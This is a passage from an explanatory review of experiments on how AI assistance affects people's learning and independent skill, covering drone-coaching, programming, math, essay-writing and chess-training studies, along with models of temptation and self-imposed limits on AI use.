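| | Improves after success | Improves after failure | Improves overall if 90% of attempts succeed | Improves overall if 30% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Skilled pilot | 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

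The coach should therefore help the beginner succeed and let the skilled pilot fail more often. The researchers found that the trained coach did help beginners more, and that its help varied sharply near the gates, where a mistake leads to a crash. But much of this pattern follows from the assumptions about how people learn, which the researchers chose because they seemed reasonable for teaching. They varied the exact probabilities during training so that the coach would not depend on one set of values.

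A more doubtful assumption is that a pilot's skill depends directly on the result of each attempt and only indirectly on who did the flying. If success means getting through a gate without crashing, a beginner steered through by the coach is as likely to improve as one who manages it alone. We therefore can't use a simulation like this to find out how much help is too much. The simulated trainee in the last section had a similar flaw, because it learned as much from being shown answers as from working alone.

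Calculating the value of independence during training would also mean simulating, at every moment, how the pilot would fly if the coach left, so the researchers used a simpler reward, the change in the pilot's skill. If skill goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to the total gain of 0.3. They proved that if one coach is at least as likely as another to raise a pilot's skill at every level, it also does at least as well on the value of independence, averaged over the positions from which pilots start. The proof assumes that more skilled pilots fly better alone and that skill never falls, but skill sometimes falls in the simulation.

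### Testing the coach on 33 people

With real pilots, the coach has to estimate skill from their flying. It keeps a separate estimate for each gate and updates it based on how quickly the pilot reaches that gate. After every three coached laps, the pilot flies one alone so the coach can measure how well they fly without its help. After a crash, the pilot restarts one gate earlier and practises the part that went wrong.

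Wang and colleagues had 33 people fly a simulated drone around a course of 12 gates, randomly assigning 11 to each of three coaches. One of the two rival coaches gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the other stepped in only as much as necessary to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same kinds of spoken instructions and visual cues. Participants flew two laps alone, trained for 15 laps over about 40 minutes, then flew two more laps alone. They controlled only roll and yaw, while software handled the rest. About three in five had never flown a drone or played a similar game.

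| Change from first to final solo laps | New coach | Fixed schedule | Minimal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in lap time | 27.9% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Fewer failures per lap | 3.52 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

Pilots failed if they had a collision or took too long to reach a gate. Those with the new coach improved significantly on both measures, those on the fixed schedule improved significantly only on failures, and those with minimal help did not improve significantly on either. Pilots also rated the new coach highest and were least likely to say it intervened too much.

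Everyone flew the final laps without a coach, so these results measure independent performance. But they don't establish that the new coach is better than the others. That requires comparing the groups directly, because one group's improvement can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the groups hardly differ. The differences between groups all favoured the new coach, but their p-values were between 0.09 and 0.16, so differences this large would appear fairly often by chance if the coaches were equally good. The estimated advantages were medium to large, and a study would need roughly 45 people per group to have a good chance of confirming the smallest.

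The study also had no group that practised without a coach. People flying alone for 40 minutes might have improved by 10 percent or by 40 percent, so we can't calculate any coach's skilling effect. Even the new coach could have slowed its pilots' learning compared with solo practice.

We also don't know how long the improvement lasted, because the final laps came straight after training and there was no later test. Research on desirable difficulties suggests that people whose coach lets them struggle might do well on a delayed test, but nobody has checked. The pilots flew the same course throughout, so they may have learned its turns more than general racing skills.

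### From steering to judgement

Flying a drone through a gate is easier to coach than diagnosing a patient. The pilot finds out within seconds whether a turn was right and can try again a minute later. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, and may not see a similar patient for months. A simulated crash also hurts nobody, whereas a hospital can't let a trainee misdiagnose a real patient just so the trainee can learn from the mistake.

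Blended control is also hard to transfer, because a drone can turn at a rate halfway between two commands, but there is no treatment halfway between surgery and sending the patient home. An adviser could blend probabilities instead. If the trainee thought an infection was 40 percent likely and the software estimated 80 percent, a λ of 0.25 would give 50 percent. But the trainee would then act on an estimate that was neither their own nor the software's, and might not understand the reasons for it.

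The pilot also doesn't have final control of the drone. When λ is above zero, the drone does something other than what the pilot commanded, and when λ is 1, the pilot's commands have no effect. That may be acceptable in a training session that people have agreed to. A doctor who is responsible for a decision would need help that leaves the decision to them, such as a hint or a question, and the study provides little evidence about how well those teach. The researchers wrote fixed rules for the coach's spoken advice and trained only its control of the drone.

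The objective is easier to apply elsewhere than the method. Designers of a diagnostic adviser could also score it on what its users can do alone, but they would need something like the pilots' solo laps to measure that. For example, trainees could regularly work through past cases with confirmed diagnoses while the software is switched off.

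## Experiments that take the AI away

The drone pilots in the last section all had a coach, so we don't know how much they would have learned by practising alone. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave some people an AI and had others do the same work without one. They then tested everyone without the AI.

### Four effects of an adviser

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that an adviser can have on people's decisions. Suppose some doctors in a hospital have used diagnostic software for several months. A doctor's chance of diagnosing the next patient correctly depends on whether they have the software now and whether they had it before:

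| Software for earlier patients | Software for this patient | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes | 85% |
| Always | Yes | 88% |
| Always | No | 62% |

The four effects are differences between these rows:

- The global effect compares doctors who always have the software with doctors who never do. Here it is 88 − 70 = +18 points.
- The immediate effect is what the software adds the first time a doctor uses it, 85 − 70 = +15 points.
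- The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before, 88 − 85 = +3 points.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the software with doctors who never had it, 62 − 70 = −8 points.

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, but the skilling effect isn't part of this sum. A hospital that compares only doctors who always have the software with doctors who never do will find an 18-point gain but miss the loss.

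The habituation effect shows whether doctors get more or less out of the software with experience. If it is negative, they may be trusting the software too much, or ignoring it because they are tired of its alerts. If it is positive but the immediate effect is negative, they probably need training with the software before they use it on patients. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing doctors to find out why their behaviour changed, because the numbers don't show this.

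### Staggered starts and stops

To estimate all four effects, researchers need doctors with each of these histories at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some doctors always have the software, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times.

Suppose the trial lasts five months. In month 4, researchers can estimate the skilling effect by comparing doctors who have just lost the software with doctors who have never had it. They can estimate the immediate effect by comparing doctors who have just received the software with those who have never had it, and the habituation effect by comparing doctors who have just received it with those who have had it since month 1.

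This design needs many doctors. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimizes the worst-case error. With 100 doctors and five months, their formulas put about 15 doctors in the group that never has the software, 12 in the group that always does, and only 7 to 9 in each group that stops in a particular month, so each month's estimate of the skilling effect depends heavily on a few doctors. By the last month, only 27 doctors contribute to the estimate of the global effect, compared with all 100 in a simple two-group trial.

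Some trials instead decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the software's advice. This uses the data more efficiently but can misestimate the software's long-run benefit. Suppose software for a yes-or-no decision is right 90 percent of the time, and constant use eventually makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. That would raise their accuracy by 16 points. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors who have the software for only half of their patients develop the habit half as strongly, so they gain 8 points. The trial would underestimate the long-run benefit by 8 points.

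Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials published between January 2023 and June 2026, and only 51 dealt with behaviour changing over time. The count is approximate, because an AI tool screened the trials and a single researcher checked its work, correcting its answer to this question for 36 trials.

The experiments below are simpler than the design Wang and Baiocchi propose. Each removes the AI once, at the same point for everyone, so it can estimate the skilling effect only at that point.

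### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the entire solution.

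Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, read code and answer questions about concepts. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The AI group had finished the earlier task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people in that group took up to 11 minutes to write questions to the assistant.

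The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. The gap in quiz scores was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think developers without AI learned more because they had to work out what had gone wrong.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group's screens and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What developers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
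|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

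The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the group without AI. They seem to have learned about as much as they would have alone, but there is little sign that the assistant helped them learn more. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

We can't conclude from this table that asking about concepts causes people to learn. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may already have known more about this kind of programming.

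The researchers assigned people to the two main groups at random, which makes the comparison between them more reliable. But they told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so the developers had a reason to finish quickly and little reason to learn. The quiz didn't ask anyone to write code, so we don't know which group could have built something new with Trio.

In the first of Shen and Tamkin's earlier trial runs, 35 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. The same problem could affect any online experiment, and if people in the comparison group secretly use AI, researchers may underestimate its effect on learning.

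### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments that also measured how often people gave up. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so this group could just type "answer?" The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

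The second experiment was similar but began with a short test of fractions. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test, with five questions before the AI disappeared and three after. Each session took about 15 minutes or less. These are the results for the final three problems:

| | Correct, AI earlier | Correct, no AI | Skipped, AI earlier | Skipped, no AI |
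|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference between the groups. Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. After these and other exclusions, the group without AI lost 26 percent of its members and the AI group lost 3 percent. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

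In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by excluding people based on the initial test, which everyone took without AI. The difference in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant. Both differences were statistically significant in the reading experiment, but that experiment was smaller and screened people with only one question.

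Skipped problems counted as wrong. Leaving them out shrinks the gaps in accuracy to about 12, 4 and 7 points, so giving up accounts for only part of the loss. People also lost nothing by skipping, so a student might try harder in an exam that mattered.

These experiments are probably better evidence of missed practice than of lost skill. One of the three final fraction problems exactly repeated an earlier one. People without AI had already tried it themselves, and had seen the correct solution if they got it wrong. Many in the AI group had probably just asked for the answer.

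After the second experiment, people reported how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers got 65 percent of the final problems right, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This suggests that hints do less harm, but again people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it got 89 percent right, while the comparison group, which had also practised alone, got 77 percent. The initial test had found no significant differences between any of these groups. It must have missed some difference in the people who chose not to use the AI, and it may have missed one in those who asked for hints.

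Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder and the AI becomes more tempting next time. This would resemble Omar's loop, except that he delegated more because his skill fell, while these people would delegate more because they had become less willing to put in effort. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

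### Putting a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again for about 8 minutes. Each request to the simulated AI revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. A third group had no AI.

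The random assignment produced only weak evidence that cheap help reduces learning. All three groups improved on average. The researchers measured improvement in correctly placed objects per minute:

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement from first to last phase | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Average time per puzzle in last phase | 92 s | 87 s | 112 s |

The difference in improvement between people who had cheap help and those who had no AI was statistically significant only on a lenient test, a one-sided one that allowed a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. Final accuracy hardly differed among the three groups. The clearest difference was that people who had received cheap help were slower in the last phase.

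About 40 percent of the people with access to the AI never asked it for help, so the groups' experiences differed less than the researchers had planned. This may partly explain the weak results.

Wu and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern when they looked at what people did. For each person, they calculated the share of time spent working on a puzzle before asking for any help. They then used a statistical model to estimate everyone's underlying ability before and after, from both speed and accuracy. In the model, the change in ability is

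δ = α₀ + α₁θ + α₂s + random variation

where θ is the person's initial ability and s is the share of time they worked independently. The estimate of α₂ was 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for longer tended to improve more. The number of requests predicted nothing once the model allowed for initial ability. Someone who thinks hard before asking for three positions may learn more than someone who immediately asks for one.

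However, the interval only just excludes zero, and the link may not be causal. People who quickly see how the puzzles work need less help, so they would work alone for longer and improve more even if asking for help did no harm. The model adjusts for people's initial skill but not for how quickly they learn. Wu and colleagues describe the result as an association.

Their data also show that assisted performance can be misleading. When they predicted people's final results from the middle phase, they overestimated how well those who had used the AI would do alone and underestimated the others.

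### Students who learned more with AI

AI access had the opposite effect in an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two-thirds of them did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without AI.

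Students without AI access got 56 percent of the first test right, and those with access did 6.7 points better. A week later, students without access got 50 percent right, and those with access did 5.1 points better. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between students). The skilling effect was positive, and most of it lasted a week.

The essays also show why researchers should test people without the AI. Access to it made little difference to the quality of the first essays. In the second essays, students who had previously had access wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, although the improvement in overall quality could be due to chance.

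Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. About 17 percent of students with AI access broke the rules during that test, compared with about 5 percent of those without it. Contractor and Reyes estimate this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. The advantage a week later suggests cheating isn't the whole explanation.

AI access didn't change how long students worked, but those with access spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. They most often asked the AI to explain a concept. They also enjoyed the task more.

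Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the AI users by their chat logs. About half mainly used AI to help them do the work, and about a third mainly had it do the work for them. Students who had AI do the work wrote much better first essays than students without AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but their second essays were no better. On the test a week later, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above students without AI, while those who used AI for help scored 0.29 above. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so we can't tell whether the two groups of AI users differed in how much they remembered. As in the other studies, people chose how to use the AI.

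Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admissions test scores gained almost nothing on the first test, while some of the stronger groups gained 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. This is worrying if schools hope that AI will help struggling students catch up, but the groups are too small for us to be confident in the difference.

These students may have gained where Shen and Tamkin's developers lost because they had more reason to learn. The developers were trying to finish quickly for a fixed fee. The students knew they would be tested, and each correct answer gave them another chance of winning a prize. They also had little else to do with the time they saved. The type of work may matter too. A developer who copies working code has completed the task and may never need to understand the code, whereas a student who gets a clear explanation of carbon capture has learned some of what will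 be on the test. Nobody has varied these conditions within a single experiment, so we don't know which of them made the difference.

### Tutors that improved unaided results

Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, people who learned with AI did 0.18 standard deviations better, but the results varied widely.

Losses were more common when the AI could do the practice for the learner. In an experiment in Turkey, high-school students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more math practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that another version of GPT-4, which gave teacher-written hints instead of full solutions, partly prevented the harm. This is better evidence for hints than the comparisons above because the students didn't choose which version to use.

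Gains were more common when the AI acted as a coach. Test scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations in two experiments where teachers guided students' practice with a chatbot, one of them in after-school English classes in Nigeria. An AI tutor based on a course's own textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations. These programs combined software, teaching and materials, so we can't credit the whole gain to the AI.

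Some of these gains lasted at least a short while. People who had practised writing cover letters with AI did 0.41 standard deviations better a day later, and an experiment on programming found a gain of the same size after a week. The second result suggests that programmers don't always learn less with AI, even though those in Shen and Tamkin's study did.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In a college physics course, Kestin and others (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students work on problems during class. A teacher choosing between the two needs this comparison, but it doesn't measure the skilling effect, because an AI tutor could be better than one kind of class and worse than another even if its students learned the same amount each time.

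### What an hour of practice can't tell us

Most of the experiments described in detail here lasted about an hour or less and tested people immediately afterwards. An immediate test could understate or overstate the lasting gap between the groups. The people who struggled without AI may remember more a month later, as research on desirable difficulties would predict. Or the people who had AI might catch up after a little practice alone. Researchers could test this by letting both groups practise without AI after the first test and measuring how quickly the gap closes.

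We also can't estimate a long-term effect by multiplying a short-term one. If 15 minutes of AI help leaves people 6 points behind, the loss might level off after a few days of use, or people might learn to use the AI differently once they notice they're falling behind. Longer experiments are rare, although one followed chess players for twelve weeks.

Small studies can also exaggerate an effect. In Shen and Tamkin's last trial run, with 20 people, the AI group scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz. In the main study, with 52 people, the difference was 0.74. They had expected the difference to shrink and chose the size of the main study accordingly.

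Most of these experiments also tested people on something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. An experienced doctor's skills might take months or years of disuse to decline. Studies of working doctors cover longer periods, but they usually lack random assignment.

These experiments also can't test whether reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other, as they do in Huang and Vishnoi's model. To test that, researchers would need to give the AI back after the test and see whether the people who did worst then relied on it most.

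Finally, the Middlebury students had a fixed period to learn, but students elsewhere often use AI to finish sooner. Without AI, students' scores rose from about 31 percent before the session to 56 percent after it. The gain was about a quarter larger for students with access to AI. If learning were proportional to study time, a student who used AI to cut that time by a little over a fifth would learn no more than one who worked without AI.

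## Who should decide when help arrives

In the last section's experiments, most people who had an AI could ask it for help whenever they liked. If instant answers deprive them of practice, designers could let the software decide when to help. But people would then lose control over when help comes, and that control is one of the conditions of autonomy discussed earlier.

### Twelve weeks with a help button

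Stefanos Poulidis tested this trade-off with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, two of the researchers behind the kitchen experiment, in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited 216 chess club members for twelve weeks of training at home, alongside their usual coaching. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the students had all trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

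The students played against a chess program matched to their level. The researchers describe the platform's two kinds of tip in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. At critical moments, everyone saw an alert that there was a best move to find. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found it, or showed them the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. A randomly chosen group differed from the rest only in having a button that revealed the best move on demand.

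In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students with only the alerts improved by 64 percent and those with the button by 30 percent. The button group did better in training games at first, but the other students eventually caught up. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that the difference in skill remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks later.

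Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games. Many said using it made them feel they had accomplished less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have reduced the gain from 64 to about 49 percent. The remaining 19 points of the difference would then come from learning less in each game.

Use of the button grew from about 5 requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last. This resembles the growing reliance in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but these students were aware of it. One told the researchers that using the button wouldn't help them win games against people later.

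### Where the losses arose

The harm came from requests for help on problems that were hard for the student but within reach, a range educational psychologists call the "zone of proximal development". Revealing the move made little difference in easy positions, where the student had little to learn from finding it, or in positions far beyond the student's ability, where they probably wouldn't have found it anyway. This finding is less certain than the main comparison because the students chose when to press the button.

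Having the button reduced learning less for more motivated students, but even they learned less with it than without it. The researchers measured motivation by how many hours a week students had spent on chess before the experiment, so these students may also have made up for lost practice elsewhere. Strong players relied on the button too much, just as beginners did.

The experiment shows that adding the button reduced students' improvement by 34 points. It doesn't show whether either version was better than practising alone, because it had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. If students who played the same games with no tips would have improved by 45 percent, the skilling effect would be +19 points for the alerts alone and −15 points for the alerts with the button. If they would have improved by only 20 percent, both effects would be positive, and if by 70 percent, both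 would be negative.

Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than students who hadn't taken part. But those students hadn't used the platform, so they had also missed its extra games, quizzes and payments. The comparison suggests that the whole programme was useful, but it doesn't show how much the AI tips contributed.

### Pointing to a decision or revealing the answer

The button gave students control over when help came, but it also gave them a stronger kind of help, because the other group never saw the best move before choosing their own. To separate these two effects, researchers could give one group a button that only shows alerts, and show another group the best move at times set by the app.

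A related experiment suggests that the kind of help matters even when people can't control it. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe how about 300 players from 55 countries played some games with alerts at critical moments, some with the best move revealed then, and some with no AI. Revealing the best move improved the immediate decision most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Alerts improved the immediate decision less, but also improved the moves after it.

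Players did better when the AI alerted them to critical positions or showed them moves than when they had no AI. For expert players, alerts provided over 70 percent of the benefit of being shown moves, while weaker players gained less from alerts. A beginner who learns that a position is critical may still not know what to look for. These results are about play within a game, so they don't show which kind of help teaches more.

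Alerts also identify critical positions for the player. Recognising these positions is part of playing well, and in a real game players must do it without help. A trainee doctor whose software flags every worrying patient might similarly become good at examining flagged patients without learning to spot them.

### Why unused help can do harm

The chess students kept pressing a button they believed was bad for them. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models how temptation can produce this kind of behaviour. In its example, a junior researcher chooses in each period between a short project, which yields a reward of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields a larger reward in the next period.

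An unskilled researcher succeeds with probability p_N when working alone and a higher probability p_A with AI. A skilled researcher always succeeds and has no use for AI. Unskilled researchers who work alone can become skilled by the next period, but those who use AI stay unskilled. The payoff in each period is

payoff = r − α(τ − r)² + G × (chance that a long project succeeds)

Here r is the expected immediate reward from the chosen option, and τ is the largest expected immediate reward of any available option. The middle term is the penalty for resisting temptation, scaled by α. G is the present value of the long project's reward, and the last term is zero for a short project.

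Because of the middle term, having AI available can make an unskilled researcher worse off. AI raises their τ from p_N to p_A, so working alone on either project takes more self-control. Without that term, the researcher could ignore the AI and be no worse off.

Suppose p_N is 0.5, p_A is 0.8 and G is 2. An unskilled researcher's payoffs for one period are then:

| | Mild temptation (α = 0.5), no AI | Mild temptation, AI available | Strong temptation (α = 1.5), no AI | Strong temptation, AI available |
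|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short project alone | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.365 |
| Long project alone | 0.875 | 0.68 | 0.625 | 0.04 |
| Short project with AI | – | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| Long project with AI | – | 1.28 | – | 0.64 |

Once skilled, the researcher gets 1.5 per period if temptation is mild and 1 if it is strong. A patient researcher (δ = 0.9) gives this period 10 percent of the total weight and all later periods together 90 percent. An impatient researcher (δ = 0.5) gives 50 percent to this period and 50 percent to all later ones. We keep G at 2 for both.

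With mild temptation, the patient researcher works alone on the long project and becomes skilled, whether or not AI is available. But when AI is available, their payoff this period is 0.68 instead of 0.875, because they have to resist using it.

The impatient researcher with mild temptation uses AI for the long project in every period and never becomes skilled, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off". This choice is worth 1.28 per period, compared with a weighted average of 1.09 for working alone first.

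Strong temptation can also change which project people choose. Without AI, both researchers would work on the long project. When AI is available, the impatient one uses it to do the short project instead. The patient one still works alone and becomes skilled, but also switches to the short project, because resisting the AI reduces the payoff of doing the long project alone to almost nothing. Fudenberg and Levine call the impatient researcher's switch "discouragement" and the patient researcher's switch "reversal", since AI changes what the patient researcher does even though they don't use it.

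The researcher switches projects because the formula squares the gap between the temptation and a project's immediate reward. The long project has no immediate reward, so its gap is the largest and its cost rises most when AI increases the temptation. If the cost were proportional to the gap, AI would lower the payoff of both projects by the same amount and the researcher wouldn't switch.

Surprisingly, AI can lead someone to acquire a skill they would otherwise choose not to learn. Suppose G is 4, α is 3.6 and the researcher is patient. Skilled researchers are certain of an immediate reward, so they are more tempted by it than unskilled ones. Resisting that temptation would reduce the value of the long project from 4 to 0.4, so they choose the short project and get 1. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 1.1 from the long project and so prefers to stay unskilled.

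Once AI is available, an unskilled researcher can get at most about 0.9 per period by using it. Working alone for one period and then being skilled is worth slightly more, about 0.92, so they acquire the skill. Fudenberg and Levine call this "encouragement", but AI encourages learning here only by making it less rewarding to remain unskilled, and the researcher is still worse off than before AI, when they got 1.1.

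The model treats all AI use as delegation from which people learn nothing, so it can't represent an alert or a good explanation. It does fit some of what the chess students reported. Glessmer notes that when the researchers asked the button group what training they would prefer in future, 40 percent chose no tips at all, more than chose any other option. In a model without temptation, nobody would gain from giving up an option. But the question was hypothetical, and some students may simply have found games without tips more satisfying. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students also described feeling unable to stop using AI that they thought was harming their learning.

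### When a delay doesn't help

If temptation is the problem, making people work alone first should help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 university students in Berlin. The students spent 25 minutes studying part of an economics textbook, then took a test without the book or any AI. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another could use it only after 10 minutes of reading, and a third had only the book.

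Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the delay would help. Students with unrestricted access to AI scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without it. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 above those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two AI groups was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066), which is weak evidence that the delay did harm and does not support the prediction that it would help.

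Students with unrestricted access read for nearly 6 minutes on average before asking anything, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could, and then fewer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students had built up questions they could otherwise have resolved while reading.

The chess students had more opportunity to avoid practice. Their button gave them the answer to the problem they were working on, whereas the Berlin students didn't know the test questions while they studied and couldn't finish early. The Berlin students also had only 25 minutes, which is too short for a habit to develop. The chess students' use of the button more than doubled over twelve weeks.

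A fixed delay is also crude because it ignores what a student is doing. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), software trained by reinforcement learning decided when students could use AI. These students learned more than those with unrestricted access, and possibly more than those with no access. Software control can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on how well the software times access.

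### A second AI that watches the first

Software designers can also try to influence how people use AI without restricting that use. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, studied ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on what a student asks ChatGPT but doesn't change ChatGPT's answers. For example, a comment may include a question about what the student has already considered.

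Eighteen graduate students tried ChatWise on programming or writing tasks and then designed improvements to it. From their comments, designs and chat logs, the researchers distinguished three kinds of authority that a learner can have:

- Task agency is authority over the direction, order and progress of the work.
- Cognitive agency is authority over which reasoning to do oneself and which to give to AI.
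- Interaction agency is authority over when, how prominently and in what form AI takes part.

The chess students in both groups had task agency because they chose every move. Students with only the alerts had to do their own reasoning and had almost no interaction agency. Those with the button had more interaction agency and more authority to decide what to think through themselves, and they used it to hand over much of their reasoning. Measures that keep people thinking can therefore reduce both kinds of authority.

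Some students said ChatWise brought them out of "autopilot mode", but others thought it misjudged them. One had already solved a programming problem and wanted help with a small formatting error, but still got a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed its advice to break a problem into steps, then got a critical comment on the steps too. Several students ignored its comments once ChatGPT had given them a full answer. In 10 of the students' 17 individual designs, the comment appeared before the student sent the question.

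Fan and colleagues ask "who regulates the regulator?" and recommend letting learners correct the second AI's judgments, postpone its comments, and change how it adapts to them. But learners who can dismiss any comment could also dismiss useful ones. The study helps identify these conflicts but doesn't show which design resolves them best, because it didn't measure learning and its participants already knew about AI and the design of learning software.

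### Paternalism and self-chosen limits

Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good without their agreement. A hospital that makes trainees practise without AI isn't necessarily being paternalistic, because it may be protecting their future patients. The charge of paternalism is more serious when the learner is the main person affected, as in chess.

The chess experiment makes a good case for some restriction on help, because the students used the button more and more even though they wanted to improve and knew it was holding them back. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of hints per session. INSEAD Knowledge recommends limiting help on problems within a student's reach and allowing it freely on others, while Knowledge at Wharton suggests helping only on problems within reach. A designer could follow the evidence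 behind both recommendations, which seem to conflict, by offering alerts on problems within reach and giving full answers only on the rest.

To do this, the software would have to identify those problems. It will leave students stuck if it overestimates their ability, and give away answers they could have found if it underestimates them. The Berlin experiment and ChatWise's misplaced warnings show how easily designers can misjudge what a learner needs.

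Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access to AI. We can use their model to work out who would agree to such a rule. Suppose each researcher in the example could choose, before feeling any temptation, to block AI until they became skilled. The impatient researcher with strong temptation would accept, because the block would raise their average payoff from 0.80 to 0.81. Both patient researchers would also accept. But the impatient researcher with mild temptation would refuse, because their payoff would fall from 1.28 to 1.19. A compulsory block would make this person skilled but worse off by their own standards.

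Letting people choose their own limits therefore seems better than imposing one on everybody, as long as they know how patient and how easily tempted they are. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson tried voluntary limits in a Python course with 217 students (*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, 2026). Early in the term, students wrote down their goals and their own rules for using AI, which they reviewed twice over the following weeks. A rule might be to work on an error for 30 minutes, then ask AI to explain the concept but not give the solution.

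Of the 185 students who completed the last review, 58 percent said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. But nobody enforced the rules, and some students who valued their rules still abandoned them under pressure. Padiyath and colleagues point out that following a rule took self-control in hundreds of separate decisions. The course had no comparison group and the results are self-reported, so we don't know whether the contracts improved learning.

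A limit that people can't immediately lift would remove more of the temptation. For example, chess students could decide each Sunday how many moves the app may reveal per game, and the app could enforce that limit until the next Sunday. This would be similar to the rule described earlier, which trainees agree to at the start. Researchers could test it by adding two groups to the chess experiment, one that sets its own limits and one that gets no tips.

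Some learners would choose a bad time to get help. The Berlin students with AI access thought it best to read for about 15 minutes before using the tutor, longer than the delay that seemed to hold some of them back. Learners should therefore be able to revise their first limit easily after a test without AI, when they can see how much they have learned.

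## Evidence from hospitals and online chess

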